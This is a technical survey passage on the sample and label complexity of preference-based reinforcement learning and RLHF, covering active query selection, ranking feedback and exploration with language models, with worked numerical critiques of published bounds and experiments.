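In the tabular setting, ignoring powers of H, REGIME needs about (S²Ad + κ²d²)/ε² pairs of trajectories but only κ²d²/ε² labels. An earlier algorithm for the same setting needed a label for every pair. Exploring without a reward gives REGIME a factor of S², compared with S for the preference-to-reward interface. In the example with 10,000 states, 10 actions and 5 features, S²Ad is 5 billion. For environments whose transitions are also linear in the features, a variant of REGIME replaces the S²Ad term with one that depends on d and H instead of S.

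*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* points out that searching for the most different pair of policies is intractable even in tabular problems. Its algorithm instead draws a reward function at random from those plausible given the data, and trains a policy for it with any standard method. In the simplest version, a person compares a trajectory from each new policy with one from the previous policy, and about κd³/ε² comparisons are enough. This is fewer than κ²d²/ε² whenever d is smaller than κ. Another version gathers unlabelled pairs until they contain a fixed proportion more information than the labelled ones, then sends the most informative pairs to people in one batch. Over T rounds, the number of batches grows only like d log T. In a simulated cart-pole balancing task, this version performed best and used far fewer queries, although a known reward function supplied the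 answers instead of people.

### Questions whose number does not depend on ε

Kong and Yang ask a person to judge one action in one state per query. After exploring, their algorithm builds a list of queries by repeatedly adding the state-action pair on which the candidate models of the person's answers disagree most. Each choice depends on the pairs already listed but not on the answers, so the person can receive the whole list in one batch.

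The query bound doesn't depend on the target accuracy ε, because the true reward of an action is either 0 or 1. Suppose people call a good action good at least 80% of the time, and call a bad one good at most 20% of the time. The learner only has to estimate the probability that people call an action good well enough to tell which side of 50% it is on. The estimated reward is then exactly right, so more labels would not improve it. A smaller ε requires more exploration, about H⁴SA/ε² + H³S²A/ε episodes in the tabular setting, but no additional labels.

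With H = 10 and d = 5, the bound is about 2,800 labels if people are right 80% of the time (Δ = 0.3) and 100,000 if they are right only 55% of the time. The condition has to hold for every state and action, so a single case that divides people almost equally makes Δ nearly zero. It should hold for the question of whether a robot has completed a backflip, which is Kong and Yang's example. It probably would not hold for whether a paragraph is good, and a reward of 0 or 1 would not capture how good the paragraph is. In a small simulation, the algorithm reached an error of 0.02 with about 70 queries, whereas a learner that did not choose its questions needed about 200.

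### A fixed reward model during policy updates

PO-RLHF is closer to how developers train language models. In each of its N phases, people compare M trajectories from earlier policies with trajectories from a fixed baseline policy, and the algorithm fits a reward model to all M answers. It then updates the policy T times using that reward model plus a bonus for visiting rarely explored states. Each update takes about M estimation steps, each of which uses two new trajectories but no labels. The algorithm therefore uses about NM labels and more than 2NTM trajectories. Du and colleagues suggest that this ratio, roughly 1 to T, explains why RLHF needs so little human feedback in practice.

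The experiment used a problem with 22 states and 5 actions, with N = 30, M = 2,500 and T between 50 and 200. For T = 100, the paper's formula gives about 15 million trajectories and 75,000 comparisons. There are only 0.5% as many comparisons as trajectories, but that is still nearly 700 for each of the 110 rewards in the table.

The ratio also depends on using the same M for labels and for policy evaluation. Du and colleagues justify this by noting that both errors shrink like M^(−1/4). But in their theorem, the error from the comparisons has an extra factor of √κ. To make it as small as the evaluation error, people would have to answer about κ² times as many comparisons, which would make the ratio κ² to T. Halving the error from the comparisons also takes 16 times as many of them in each phase.

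### Ranking several options at once

A person who ranks K options gives more information than one who compares two. The usual model of such rankings is Plackett–Luce, which extends the Bradley–Terry model. In this model, the person ranks an option first with probability proportional to e^r, where r is the option's reward, then picks second place from the remaining options in the same way, and so on.

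Wang and colleagues show that under this model, a ranking of K trajectories can replace about K/2 comparisons. The results for pairs that don't overlap are independent, and each follows the Bradley–Terry model. Ranking a list of K/2 copies of τ and K/2 copies of τ₀ therefore gives K/2 independent comparisons of τ with τ₀, which are the repeats the preference-to-reward interface requires. This reduces the number of queries by a factor of min{K, m}, up to constants. Lists longer than 2m don't help further, because a ranking of 2m trajectories already provides all m repeats.

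Wang and colleagues suspect that this saving is an artefact of the model. Suppose τ is better than τ₀ by 1, so that a single comparison picks the worse one 27% of the time. If people rank 11 copies of each, then under the Plackett–Luce model the worse one wins most of the 11 pairs only 5% of the time, as if pasting the same text 11 times made people far more reliable. In reality, someone who misjudges a text will misjudge all its copies, so the ranking contains no more information than one comparison.

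A list of different options is more realistic. In *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models*, Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli (2026) assume that a person perceives each option's value with an independent error of variance at most V, and ranks the options by perceived value. The errors can follow any log-concave distribution, such as the normal or logistic, and the Plackett–Luce model is a special case. The learner must put the k options in order, but may misorder options whose values differ by less than ε. When ε is small compared with √V, about V/ε² full rankings are enough, and this number depends only logarithmically on k. A learner limited to pairs would need on the order of kV/ε² comparisons in the worst case, because each comparison involves only two options. So ranking can reduce the number of queries by a factor of about k without any copies, as long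 as misjudging one option doesn't affect how the person judges the others.

Much of this benefit disappears if people only name the best option. Alovisetti and colleagues prove that the number of answers needed then depends on the lowest probability with which any option wins. Under the Plackett–Luce model, an option 5 units below the best one wins less than 0.7% of the time, so it is hard to rank among the weaker options. This difficulty matters less to a developer who wants only the best response. *Combinatorial Reinforcement Learning with Preference Feedback* (Lee and Oh, 2025) studies this kind of answer in settings such as recommender systems, where a user picks one item from a set and the choice can affect what happens later.

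Lee, Yi and Oh (2025) say in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons* that several earlier guarantees for rankings did not improve as the ranked lists got longer, and some got worse. They describe their own bound as the first for ranking feedback in preference-based reinforcement learning that explicitly improves with the number of options.

All these results count a ranking as one query, however long it takes. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that rankings burden annotators more than comparisons do. Someone who sorts eight responses by comparing two at a time may need 16 comparisons, although they need to read each response only once. In the experiments of *Comparing Few to Rank Many* (2024), longer lists reduced the number of answers needed, but the paper recommends keeping K small because people can't rank many options well.

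Developers often don't use the full information in a ranking. Tang and Feng argue in *Beyond Pairwise* that splitting rankings into pairs, as Ouyang and colleagues did, can distort the preferences in those rankings. Their method trains a language model directly on rankings or on people's top few choices. It also works with choice models other than Plackett–Luce, including some that describe preferences as orderings without giving each response a numerical reward.

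## Asking only when the answer is uncertain

Several algorithms in the last section choose all their questions before any are answered. A learner can also decide after each round whether to ask about the two trajectories it has just produced. Wu and Sun designed PR-LSVI (preference-based and randomised least-squares value iteration) to work this way. No earlier algorithm for learning from preferences had both a polynomial running time and worst-case regret that grows more slowly than T, even for problems with a small table of states. The preference-to-reward interface can also run in polynomial time, but its guarantee covers only the final policy.

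### Why earlier methods could not plan

Ordinary reinforcement learning plans by dynamic programming, which finds the best action in each state at the last step, then at the step before, and so on back to the start. With 10 states, 2 actions and 10 steps, this takes 200 small calculations instead of a search through 2^100 policies. But dynamic programming works only when the quantity to maximise is a sum over steps.

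People judge whole trajectories, so optimistic algorithms for preferences maximise an objective that includes a bonus for uncertainty about the whole trajectory. Suppose the value of a feature is unknown. One action raises the feature by 1 at the first step, and another lowers it by 1 at the second. Each step's reward is uncertain, but the two changes cancel, so the total reward is certain. The right bonus for the second action therefore depends on what happened at the first step, which dynamic programming does not track.

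Methods that add a separate bonus at each step don't work here, because they need the reward of each step, which comparisons of whole trajectories don't reveal. Earlier algorithms therefore searched for the pair of policies that differed most, or kept explicit sets of candidate policies. Both approaches are intractable even when the states and actions fit in a small table.

### How PR-LSVI works

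PR-LSVI assumes that the reward and the transition probabilities are both linear in d known features of the state and action. A table of states and actions is a special case, with one feature per entry. In each round, the algorithm does the following:

1. It fits a reward parameter θ̂ to all the answers so far by maximum likelihood.
2. It draws a random parameter from a Gaussian distribution centred on θ̂, with covariance σ²Σ⁻¹. Here Σ is the identity matrix plus the sum of zzᵀ over all pairs that people have compared, where z is the difference between the two trajectories' total features. The noise is therefore largest in directions that the comparisons have hardly measured.
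3. It plans backwards from the last step using the random reward. It estimates the value of future states by least squares on past transitions and adds Gaussian noise to that estimate too. Where it has little data on a state and action, it substitutes the highest value that the remaining steps could yield.
4. It runs the new policy once and the previous round's policy once.
5. It computes how much two reward parameters drawn from the distribution in step 2 would disagree, on average, about the reward gap between the two trajectories. If the answer is more than a threshold ε₀, a person compares the trajectories. Otherwise nobody does, and only the data on transitions grow.

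The noise takes the place of an optimistic bonus. With at least a constant probability, the planned policy's value under the random draw is at least as high as the best policy's true value, so the learner keeps trying policies that might be good. The size of the noise reflects uncertainty about whole trajectories, but each draw is an ordinary reward function that assigns a number to every step, so the learner can plan with dynamic programming.

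Step 4 uses the previous policy as the opponent because two trajectories from the same policy become more alike as the policy settles down, and comparing them then reveals little. The proof also requires that the opponent not depend on the current round's noise, which is true of the previous policy. Each policy serves once as the new policy and once as the opponent, so the opponents only double the regret.

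Step 5 requires no sampling because, by a calculation in Wu and Sun's proof, the average disagreement equals 2σ‖z‖_{Σ⁻¹}/√π, where ‖z‖_{Σ⁻¹} = √(zᵀΣ⁻¹z). The average depends on which pairs people have compared but not on their answers. The other steps take time polynomial in d, H and the number of actions if maximum likelihood is tractable, as it is for the Bradley–Terry model.

### What the theorem guarantees

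Let B be a bound on the length of the true reward parameter, and let γ² = κ + B². With high probability, PR-LSVI satisfies

Regret = Õ(ε₀T√d + d³H^(5/2)γ√T + d^(17/2)H^(11/2)γ³),

Queries = Õ(d⁴γ⁴/ε₀²).

The first regret term comes from the questions the algorithm does not ask. The second comes from exploration, and the third is start-up regret that does not grow with T.

These powers make the bound enormous even for the small table above. The table has d = 20 and H = 10, and κ is about 22,000 because people compare whole trajectories. The start-up term is then about 10^23, ignoring logarithms. Each round adds at most 20 to the regret, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for the first 5 × 10^21 rounds. PR-LSVI replaces an exponential search with a polynomial calculation, but we can't use this bound to predict how well it would do on a real problem.

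The query bound is looser than it needs to be. The algorithm asks a person a question only if ‖z‖_{Σ⁻¹} exceeds a level proportional to ε₀/σ. By a standard result, the squares of these norms sum to at most about d over all the questions, ignoring logarithmic factors, so there are at most about dσ²/ε₀² questions. Since σ is about γ√d, this is about d²γ²/ε₀², which in the example is smaller than the stated bound by a factor of about 10 million.

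*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* leaves planning to a standard reinforcement learning method. Its regret bound grows like √(κd³T), so the factor d³ becomes d^(3/2). The bound does not require linear transitions, but it assumes that the chosen method finds a nearly optimal policy for whatever reward it receives. It therefore does not count the exploration that method needs to do in the environment.

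### Regret against questions

To see how regret depends on the number of questions, set the threshold to ε₀ = T^(−c) for some c between 0 and 1/2, and ignore everything except T. The cost of unasked questions, ε₀T, becomes T^(1−c), which is at least as large as √T. The number of questions, 1/ε₀², becomes T^(2c). For a million rounds this gives:

| c | Threshold ε₀ | Regret | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
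| 0 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| 1/4 | 0.032 | 32,000 | 1,000 |
| 1/3 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1/2 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

Halving the regret takes four times as many questions.

Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023) prove in *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries* that no algorithm can improve on this trade-off in the worst case. If an algorithm's expected regret is at most of order T^(1−c) on every problem, then on some problem it must ask on the order of T^(2c) questions. Their result is for contextual bandits, which are single-step decision processes, so it also covers the setting of PR-LSVI.

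To see where the numbers come from, suppose one of two options is better by 0.032. Identifying the better one takes on the order of 1/0.032² answers, or about 1,000. A learner that asks far fewer questions has to guess, and a wrong guess loses 0.032 in each of a million rounds, or 32,000 in total. The lower bound settles only the dependence on T, and Wu and Sun leave open how much the powers of d and H could shrink.

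A cruder learner achieves the same trade-off in T. It asks a question in each of the first 1,000 rounds, then stops asking and uses one of the policies from those rounds, picked at random, for the rest. If its regret in the first 1,000 rounds is of order √1,000, or about 32, the chosen policy's expected regret is about 0.032 per round. Over a million rounds, that again adds up to about 32,000. So if later rounds resemble the early ones, choosing questions by their uncertainty does not improve the worst-case rate in T. It can help only on easier problems or by reducing factors other than T.

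### Thompson sampling for other reward models

For rewards that aren't linear in known features, Wu and Sun propose an algorithm based on Thompson sampling. The learner starts with a prior distribution over possible reward functions and environments, and uses Bayes' rule to update it to a posterior from the answers and transitions it observes. In each round, it draws one reward function and one environment from the posterior and finds the policy that would be best if both were correct. It runs this policy and the previous round's policy to get two trajectories, and asks a person to compare them only if reward functions drawn from the posterior disagree enough about them.

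The guarantee has the same form as before, with regret of order T^(1−c) for T^(2c) questions. The factors in front now depend on κ and on versions of the eluder dimension for the reward and environment classes. But the theorem bounds the average regret over problems drawn from the prior, so it gives no useful guarantee for people's actual preferences if the developer's prior gives them very little weight.

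The theorem also assumes that the learner can draw from the exact posterior, which is the main computational obstacle. For a neural network, developers have to approximate the posterior, for example by training several copies on resampled data and picking one at random. Wu and Sun cite good results from this approach in ordinary reinforcement learning, but their proof doesn't cover it. Developers can also use the disagreement between several reward models as a simple way to choose questions. Christiano and colleagues selected video clips this way in 2017, but in some tasks it did worse than choosing at random.

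### When one option is clearly better

The lower bound uses a different hard problem for each run length T, and the gap between the two options is smaller for longer runs. If the best action instead beats every other by at least a fixed gap Δ in every situation, the learner can eventually stop asking for feedback.

AURORA, the algorithm of Sekhari and colleagues, keeps every preference function consistent with the answers so far and lists the action that each function ranks first. If the list contains only one action, the learner takes it without asking. Otherwise, it draws two actions from the list and a person compares them. Apart from logarithms and a measure of the size of the function class, the number of questions is at most the smaller of T and A³d²/Δ², where A is the number of actions and d is the eluder dimension. The regret is at most the smaller of √(AT) and A²d/Δ. The learner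 does not need to know Δ.

With A = 10, d = 5 and Δ = 0.1, the bound is 2.5 million questions, no matter how long the learner runs. It holds only if near-ties are extremely rare. Sekhari and colleagues extend it to problems where some rounds have a gap below Δ by adding a term that grows with the square of the number of such rounds. With 10 actions and a million rounds, if about 3,200 rounds (0.3%) or more have a gap below Δ, the extended bound is no better than asking in every round.

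The same method can learn a multi-step task from an expert by running one copy of AURORA for each step. The expert compares two actions by how much reward would follow if the expert took over afterwards. The learner can end up better than the expert, because an expert may recognise the better of two actions without being able to think of it. The number of questions rises by a factor of H, the number of steps.

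A factor of A³ makes AURORA impractical for language models, which can produce an enormous number of responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji, He and Gu, 2024) removes this factor for linear rewards. Its algorithm, APPO, needs about d²/Δ² questions, or 2,500 in the same example. Like PR-LSVI, APPO asks only if ‖z‖_{Σ⁻¹} exceeds a threshold. The threshold is low enough that when APPO doesn't ask, the error in the estimated rewards is smaller than Δ. The response with the highest estimate is then the best one, so the round adds no regret.

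For this guarantee to hold, the developer must know Δ to set the threshold. Ji and colleagues suggest trying several values if it is unknown. Their stated bound omits κ, which appears squared in the proof. APPO also draws the second response uniformly from all possible responses and counts only the first response's regret. For a language model, a uniformly random response would be a meaningless string of tokens, so comparing another response with it would reveal little. A fixed gap is also as hard to justify for text as the margin Kang assumes.

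### Choosing from a pool of pairs

Developers often have a large pool of unlabelled pairs but can afford to label only some of them. They can use rules from the statistical theory of experimental design to choose which ones. A D-optimal design maximizes the determinant of Σ, which shrinks the volume of the set of plausible reward parameters. A G-optimal design minimizes the largest uncertainty about any single pair.

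*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* applies the D-optimal rule to each batch of trajectory pairs. It repeatedly picks the pair that increases the determinant most, and stops once the determinant is as large as it would be if people had judged every pair once. Suppose the 100 pairs in a batch differ in only one feature, 90 of them by 0.1 and 10 by 1. The information in a pair grows with the square of this difference, so judging all 100 would yield 90 × 0.01 + 10 × 1 = 10.9 units. Judging the 10 pairs with the larger difference, and one of them a second time, yields 11 units, so the rule stops after 11 questions. But if all 100 pairs differ by the same amount, the rule needs all 100 questions. The paper's regret bound also doesn't guarantee fewer questions in the worst case, as the lower bound requires.

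This version of the determinant ignores the slope of the link function, so it favours pairs with large differences, even though people's answers to those pairs may be too one-sided to provide much information.

Zhao and Jun (2026) raise a different objection in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*. Both designs account for how uncertain a reward gap is, but not for whether the gap could be zero. Suppose the estimated gap for one pair is 2, give or take 1.5, and for another it is 0.1, give or take 0.3. The first estimate is much less precise, but the first pair's winner is already clear. If the aim is to predict which response people prefer, the next question should be about the second pair.

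Their greedy rule gives each pair a score, which is the margin of error minus the size of the estimated gap. The two pairs score −0.5 and 0.2, so the rule picks the second. Zhao and Jun compare it with a G-optimal rule on d pairs that share no features. One pair has a small gap ε, and the rest have a gap of 1. The G-optimal rule needs about d/ε² labels because it spreads them almost equally across the pairs, including those whose winner is already clear. The greedy rule needs about d + 1/ε². With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is 200 labels instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

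Whether this is the right way to allocate labels depends on what the reward model is for. If ε is 0.01, about 99% of the greedy rule's labels go to a pair on which a mistake would lower a policy's reward by only 0.01. Zhao and Jun argue that a reward model should rank all responses correctly, not just find the best one. They leave open how its accuracy affects the language model trained with it.

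A second algorithm in the same paper has a general guarantee that adapts to the problem. Its main term is ρ⋆, the number of labels needed under the best possible allocation of questions among pairs, ignoring constants and logarithms. For pairs that share no features, ρ⋆ is the sum of 1/(σ′ · gap²) over the pairs, where σ′ is the link's slope at the true gap. Zhao and Jun prove a lower bound that matches ρ⋆ up to a factor of about κ/8, which is 19 if the largest gap is 5 and 2,750 if it is 10.

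The guarantee has other terms that can be far larger. In the example with 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, ρ⋆ is about 900, but at 95% confidence the formula for the length of the algorithm's initial warm-up phase gives more than 200 million labels. Zhao and Jun used only 5d warm-up labels in their simulation. Their theory also assumes that no pair is exactly tied and that people can judge the same pair many times with independent errors.

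### Tests on language models

Ji and colleagues tested a practical relative of APPO, called ADPO, on a 7-billion-parameter model, Zephyr. They used a dataset of about 62,000 response pairs with existing labels and revealed a label only when the algorithm requested it. ADPO computes the reward gap implied by the current policy, as in DPO. If the gap is below a threshold, it uses the human label. If the gap is larger, it trains on the model's own prediction, called a pseudo-label. (The published formula has the inequality the other way round, but the paper's explanation and its label counts show that small gaps trigger the requests.)

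Six standard benchmarks measured the result. One of them, TruthfulQA, tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

| Training | Human labels | Average of six | TruthfulQA | Average of other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 57.29 | 40.36 | 60.68 |
| DPO, stopped early | 35,700 | 58.60 | 41.41 | 62.04 |
| DPO, all pairs | 62,000 | 58.66 | 41.88 | 62.01 |
| ADPO without pseudo-labels | 38,000 | 58.46 | 41.39 | 61.87 |
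| ADPO | 32,000 | 59.01 | 45.52 | 61.70 |

ADPO had a higher average than DPO with 52% of the labels, but the improvement seems to come from its pseudo-labels rather than its choice of questions. Ji and colleagues conclude that ADPO selects the most informative pairs, yet without pseudo-labels its selection rule did no better than DPO did with a similar number of unselected pairs. Two further runs without pseudo-labels, using 40,000 and 43,000 labels, averaged 58.44 and 58.50, also below DPO's 58.60. Plain DPO gained only 0.06 points from its last 26,000 labels, so stopping early would have saved almost as many labels as ADPO did. ADPO's whole advantage comes from TruthfulQA, and on the other five benchmarks it did slightly worse than DPO.

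ADPO's average score also depended on the threshold. It was 58.12 with a threshold that led to 16,000 labels and 58.80 with one that led to 43,000, both lower than with 32,000. None of these benchmarks measures which answers people prefer, so the results don't show whether ADPO learned the preferences in the data better.

ADPO's test also differs from the one in APPO's theory because it measures how close the estimated gap is to zero, not how uncertain the estimate is. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference policy and every implied gap is zero, so ADPO requests a label for every pair, however similar the pairs are. Later, if the estimated gap for a pair is large but has the wrong sign, ADPO trains the model on its own wrong label instead of requesting a human label that could correct it.

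Zhao and Jun tested the selection of pairs more directly. Using Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, they kept a 2-billion-parameter language model fixed and trained only a linear reward on its features. Each method chose 50 pairs at a time, and results were averaged over 50 runs. The greedy rule predicted held-out preferences more accurately than five alternatives, including random choice. The D-optimal rule did well early but improved little after that. Uncertainty sampling, which picks the pairs whose estimated gap is closest to zero, started slowly but eventually came close to the greedy rule. Zhao and Jun plot accuracy against the number of labels but do not state what share of labels the greedy rule saves.

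They also used the reward models to pick the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts, with two other reward models as judges. The greedy rule had a higher average than every alternative at all three label budgets, though some confidence intervals included zero. Its lead over the D-optimal rule was among the smaller ones.

In a simulation with artificial preferences, uncertainty sampling did much worse than random choice. The pool had 100 pairs described by 15 features. Sixty were easy pairs with large reward gaps, and their feature differences pointed in many directions. The other 40 had tiny gaps and feature differences that pointed in almost the same direction. Uncertainty sampling kept selecting those 40, so its labels gave a lot of information about one direction and little about the rest. Even after 20,000 labels, its estimates for many of the easy pairs were too imprecise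 to establish the better option. Random choice drew 60% of its questions from the easy pairs and so covered the other directions. Zhao and Jun's second algorithm, which uses both the size of a gap and the precision of its estimate, established the winner for more pairs in this simulation than any of the alternatives.

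## The computing cost of exploring with a language model

PR-LSVI runs in time polynomial in the number of actions, which is impractical when every possible text is an action, because there are far too many texts to list. The only practical way to find good texts is to sample from the model, so Foster and colleagues measure computation by the number of samples. An algorithm's running time is at least the number of samples it draws, so a lower bound on the number of samples is also a lower bound on running time.

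### Two kinds of access to the model

Their results concern linear softmax policies. For d features φ(x, y) and a parameter vector θ, such a policy is

π_θ(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(⟨θ, φ(x, y)⟩/β).

This is the tilt formula with a linear reward. If the true reward has parameter θ⋆, then π_θ⋆ maximizes J_β. The reference policy corresponds to θ = 0. The class is a simple model of a network in which only the last layer changes during training.

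The learner accesses the model through one of two sampling oracles. With the weak oracle, it submits a prompt and receives a response drawn from the reference policy, along with the response's features. With the strong oracle, it also chooses θ, and the response is drawn from π_θ. In both cases, the learner knows a response's features only after drawing it.

Every language model provides the weak oracle. The strong oracle can require a lot of computation, because π_θ reweights whole responses, and a model that writes one token at a time may have no direct way to sample from the reweighted distribution. For instance, greedy sampling needs a draw from a tilted policy in every round, and its regret bounds don't include the computation needed for these draws.

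The coverage coefficient C is the largest factor by which the best policy raises any response's probability over the reference. It is at most exp(R_max/β). Suppose one answer to a prompt has reward 1 and all others have reward 0, the reference model gives this answer once in 10,000 draws, and β = 0.05. Tilting multiplies the answer's odds by e^20, so the best policy gives it more than 99.99% of the time, and C is about 10,000.

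### Exploring by chance

In each round, online DPO draws two responses from its current policy, and a person picks the better one. The algorithm then refits the policy to all the comparisons so far. This exploration is passive, since the algorithm finds new responses only by chance. In the example, a pair drawn from the reference policy includes the good answer about once in 5,000 rounds. Until the good answer appears, people only compare bad answers.

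Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, prove that online DPO can take exponentially many rounds to get close to the optimum. They construct a problem with two responses in which online DPO, with constant probability, stays at least 1/8 below the optimum for ½ · exp(1/(8β)) rounds. That is about 134,000 rounds at β = 0.01 but only 6 at β = 0.05, so the bound is large only when the penalty is weak. Up to constants, including the one in the exponent, online DPO needs at least min{C, exp(R_max/β)} labels.

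### XPO's exploration bonus

XPO draws its second response from the reference policy and adds a bonus to the DPO objective. After each round, it picks the policy that maximises

(DPO log-likelihood) − α · Σᵢ log π(y′ᵢ | xᵢ),

where y′ᵢ is the response that the reference gave in round i, and α > 0 sets the strength of the bonus. A policy therefore scores higher if it makes these familiar responses less likely.

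The link to optimism comes from the DPO identity r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x). Suppose the data already determine the reward of a familiar response. A policy that gives this response a lower probability must have a larger Z(x), so its implicit reward model assigns higher rewards to other responses. The learner tries those responses and finds out whether they are good.

XPO's label bound depends on coverability rather than on C. Coverability measures how well the best possible sampling distribution would cover every policy in the class. If only two responses are possible, sampling each half the time covers every policy to within a factor of 2, however rarely the reference produces one of them. For linear softmax policies and numerical rewards, about d²/ε² labels are enough, whether the reference produces the good answer once in 10,000 draws or once in a million.

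In a small experiment, Xie and colleagues found that XPO needed significantly less preference data than other DPO variants to match their performance. But XPO only slightly outperformed iterative DPO in the SE-POPO experiments described earlier.

The bonus also makes XPO hard to compute. It involves one response at a time, so Z(x) no longer cancels, which leaves a sum over every possible response in the objective. For linear softmax policies, the DPO likelihood is concave, but adding the convex bonus can create many local peaks. Xie and colleagues expect the problem to become harder as β shrinks, which is when deliberate exploration matters most.

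### Why coverage is necessary

To prove the lower bound on draws mentioned in the first section, Foster and colleagues construct a problem with one prompt. The reference almost always gives a null response, which has reward 0 and an all-zero feature vector. With a small probability p, it gives a hidden response, which has reward 1 and the feature vector θ⋆. All other possible responses have reward 0 and never appear. Both θ⋆ and the identity of the hidden response are random.

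Until the learner draws the hidden response, every draw returns the null response and reveals nothing. The learner can guess the hidden response and ask for its reward, but this works only if it asks about a sizeable share of all possible responses. It can also use the strong oracle to try different values of θ. This raises the chance of drawing the hidden response only if θ points in roughly the same direction as θ⋆, and in high dimensions a guessed direction is almost always nearly perpendicular to θ⋆.

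The theorem states that an algorithm must either label at least an eighth of all possible responses or draw a number of responses on the order of

min{exp(β²d/2), exp(1/(2β)), C}.

With p = 1/10,000 and β = 0.05, the last term is the smallest when d is above about 7,400, so the learner needs on the order of 10,000 draws. The learner has a 63% chance of seeing the good answer within 10,000 draws from the reference, and a 95% chance within 30,000.

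The first term matters when there are few features. With d = 5, about 18% of randomly chosen directions are close enough to θ⋆ that π_θ produces the hidden response at least half the time. A learner with the strong oracle would find that response within a few tries. A learner with only the weak oracle still needs about 10,000 draws, because each draw succeeds with probability 1/10,000 regardless of the number of features.

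Ignoring constants, and assuming enough features for the first term not to matter, the results compare as follows:

| | Labels | Responses drawn from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | At least min{C, exp(R_max/β)} | Two per round |
| XPO | About d²/ε² | Two per round, plus those needed to compute the bonus |
| Any algorithm that labels only a small share of the possible responses | Can be far below C | At least min{C, exp(R_max/β)} |

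A weaker target needs fewer draws. At β = 0.2, the best policy in the example gives the good answer only about 1.5% of the time, so C is about 146.

### SpannerSampling

A learner that must draw 10,000 responses doesn't have to ask about all of them. SpannerSampling, Foster and colleagues' own algorithm, uses a response's features to decide whether it is worth a label. In its first phase, it looks for a small set of informative pairs, called a spanner:

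1. Draw many pairs of responses to each prompt from the reference policy.
2. For each pair, compute ‖z‖_{Σ⁻¹}, where z is the difference in features and Σ summarises the pairs labelled so far.
3. If this uncertainty exceeds a threshold, obtain the rewards of both responses and add the pair to the data.

In the hidden-response problem, pairs of null responses have z = 0 and never trigger a label request, so the algorithm makes its first request when it draws a pair that contains the hidden response. In general, the number of requests in this phase has a limit that depends on d and the threshold, not on how many pairs the algorithm draws, so it can search longer without using more labels.

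The second phase fills in what the spanner missed. Each round has four steps:

1. Fit θ to all the observed reward differences by least squares.
2. Draw an anchor response to a new prompt from the reference policy.
3. Draw another response from the reference policy tilted by the estimated reward gap over the anchor. If the gap is too uncertain, count it as zero.
4. Obtain the rewards of both responses and add them to the data.

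At the end, the algorithm returns one of the policies from the second phase at random.

Step 3 makes its tilted draw by rejection sampling, which draws responses from the reference and accepts each with a probability proportional to exp(gap/β). This takes about C draws if no response's probability has to rise by much more than a factor of C. An unreliable estimate could break that condition by assigning a huge reward to some strange response, so the algorithm ignores uncertain gaps.

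SpannerSampling needs on the order of R_max²d²/(β · min{ε, β}) labels, and the number of draws is of order C · R_max²/β² times the square of the number of labels, up to logarithms. For d = 5, ε = 0.1 and β = 0.05, it needs 10,000 labels, compared with 2,500 for XPO. Once ε is below β, SpannerSampling has the faster 1/ε rate. At ε = 0.01, it needs 50,000 labels, compared with 250,000 for XPO. If the good answer appeared once in a million draws, passive exploration would need about a million labels, while SpannerSampling's label bound would stay the same.

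The upper bound on draws is much less practical. For C = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, it is 4 × 10^14, while the lower bound is about 10,000. The two bounds match only in how they depend on C, and Foster and colleagues leave open how much the other factors can be reduced.

The finished policy also takes a lot of computation to run. It works by sampling from the original model, and needs on the order of C draws for each answer, up to logarithmic factors. With the paper's constants and 10,000 rounds of exploration, it would draw about 25 million responses just to estimate the normalising constant before answering one prompt.

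### Why cleverer training objectives don't solve the problem

Developers would rather change the training objective, as XPO does, than run a search for every response. Foster and colleagues call exploration "proper" if every response sent for labelling is sampled in the ordinary way from some policy π_θ in the class. Any method that explores by sampling this way from trained policies in the class is therefore proper, whatever its objective.

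They prove that no proper algorithm can guarantee both a polynomial number of labels and a polynomial running time, even if the running time may also grow polynomially with exp(1/β). The theorem assumes the randomised exponential time hypothesis, a standard conjecture that certain logic problems take exponential time even for randomised algorithms.

The proof encodes a satisfiability problem in the features. Each useful response represents a clause, and each θ represents an assignment of true or false to the variables. The policy π_θ almost always gives a useless null response unless its assignment satisfies a large share of the clauses, so finding a policy worth exploring with is as hard as solving the satisfiability problem. If the conjecture is true, no polynomial-time implementation of XPO works for all linear softmax problems.

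SpannerSampling avoids this result because it draws many responses and selects which ones to label, and because its tilted policy ignores uncertain gaps. The theorem restricts only the policies used for exploration, so a learner could search this way during training and deploy an ordinary π_θ at the end. The theorem is also a worst-case result, and gradient methods may optimise XPO's objective well enough on real data.

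### Exploring token by token

A language model, like offline data on trajectories, can cover single steps well but whole responses poorly. If it generates each correct token of a 14-token answer with probability 1/2, it produces the whole answer once in 16,384 draws on average, even though the best policy at most doubles the probability of any token. A learner that could search at each token separately would need far fewer draws.

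Foster and colleagues' MTSS is a multi-turn version of SpannerSampling that learns to choose the last token first and then works backwards to the beginning. At each position, it keeps a small set of informative partial responses and restarts generation from them, which is possible with a language model. It still receives rewards only for whole responses. The number of draws is polynomial in the largest token-level ratio, so it can be exponentially smaller than with SpannerSampling.

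MTSS requires the best policy to be a linear softmax policy at every token. A linear reward for the whole response doesn't guarantee this, because the best next token depends on all possible continuations, and their combined value may not be linear in the features. Foster and colleagues regard the result as a proof of concept because its other polynomial factors are much worse than SpannerSampling's.

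*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) shows how much harder the problem can be under different assumptions. In their setting, each prompt has one correct response of N tokens, each chosen from k options, and a checker reports only whether the whole response is correct. They assume that when the earlier tokens are correct, a linear score ranks the correct next token above the others by a margin γ.

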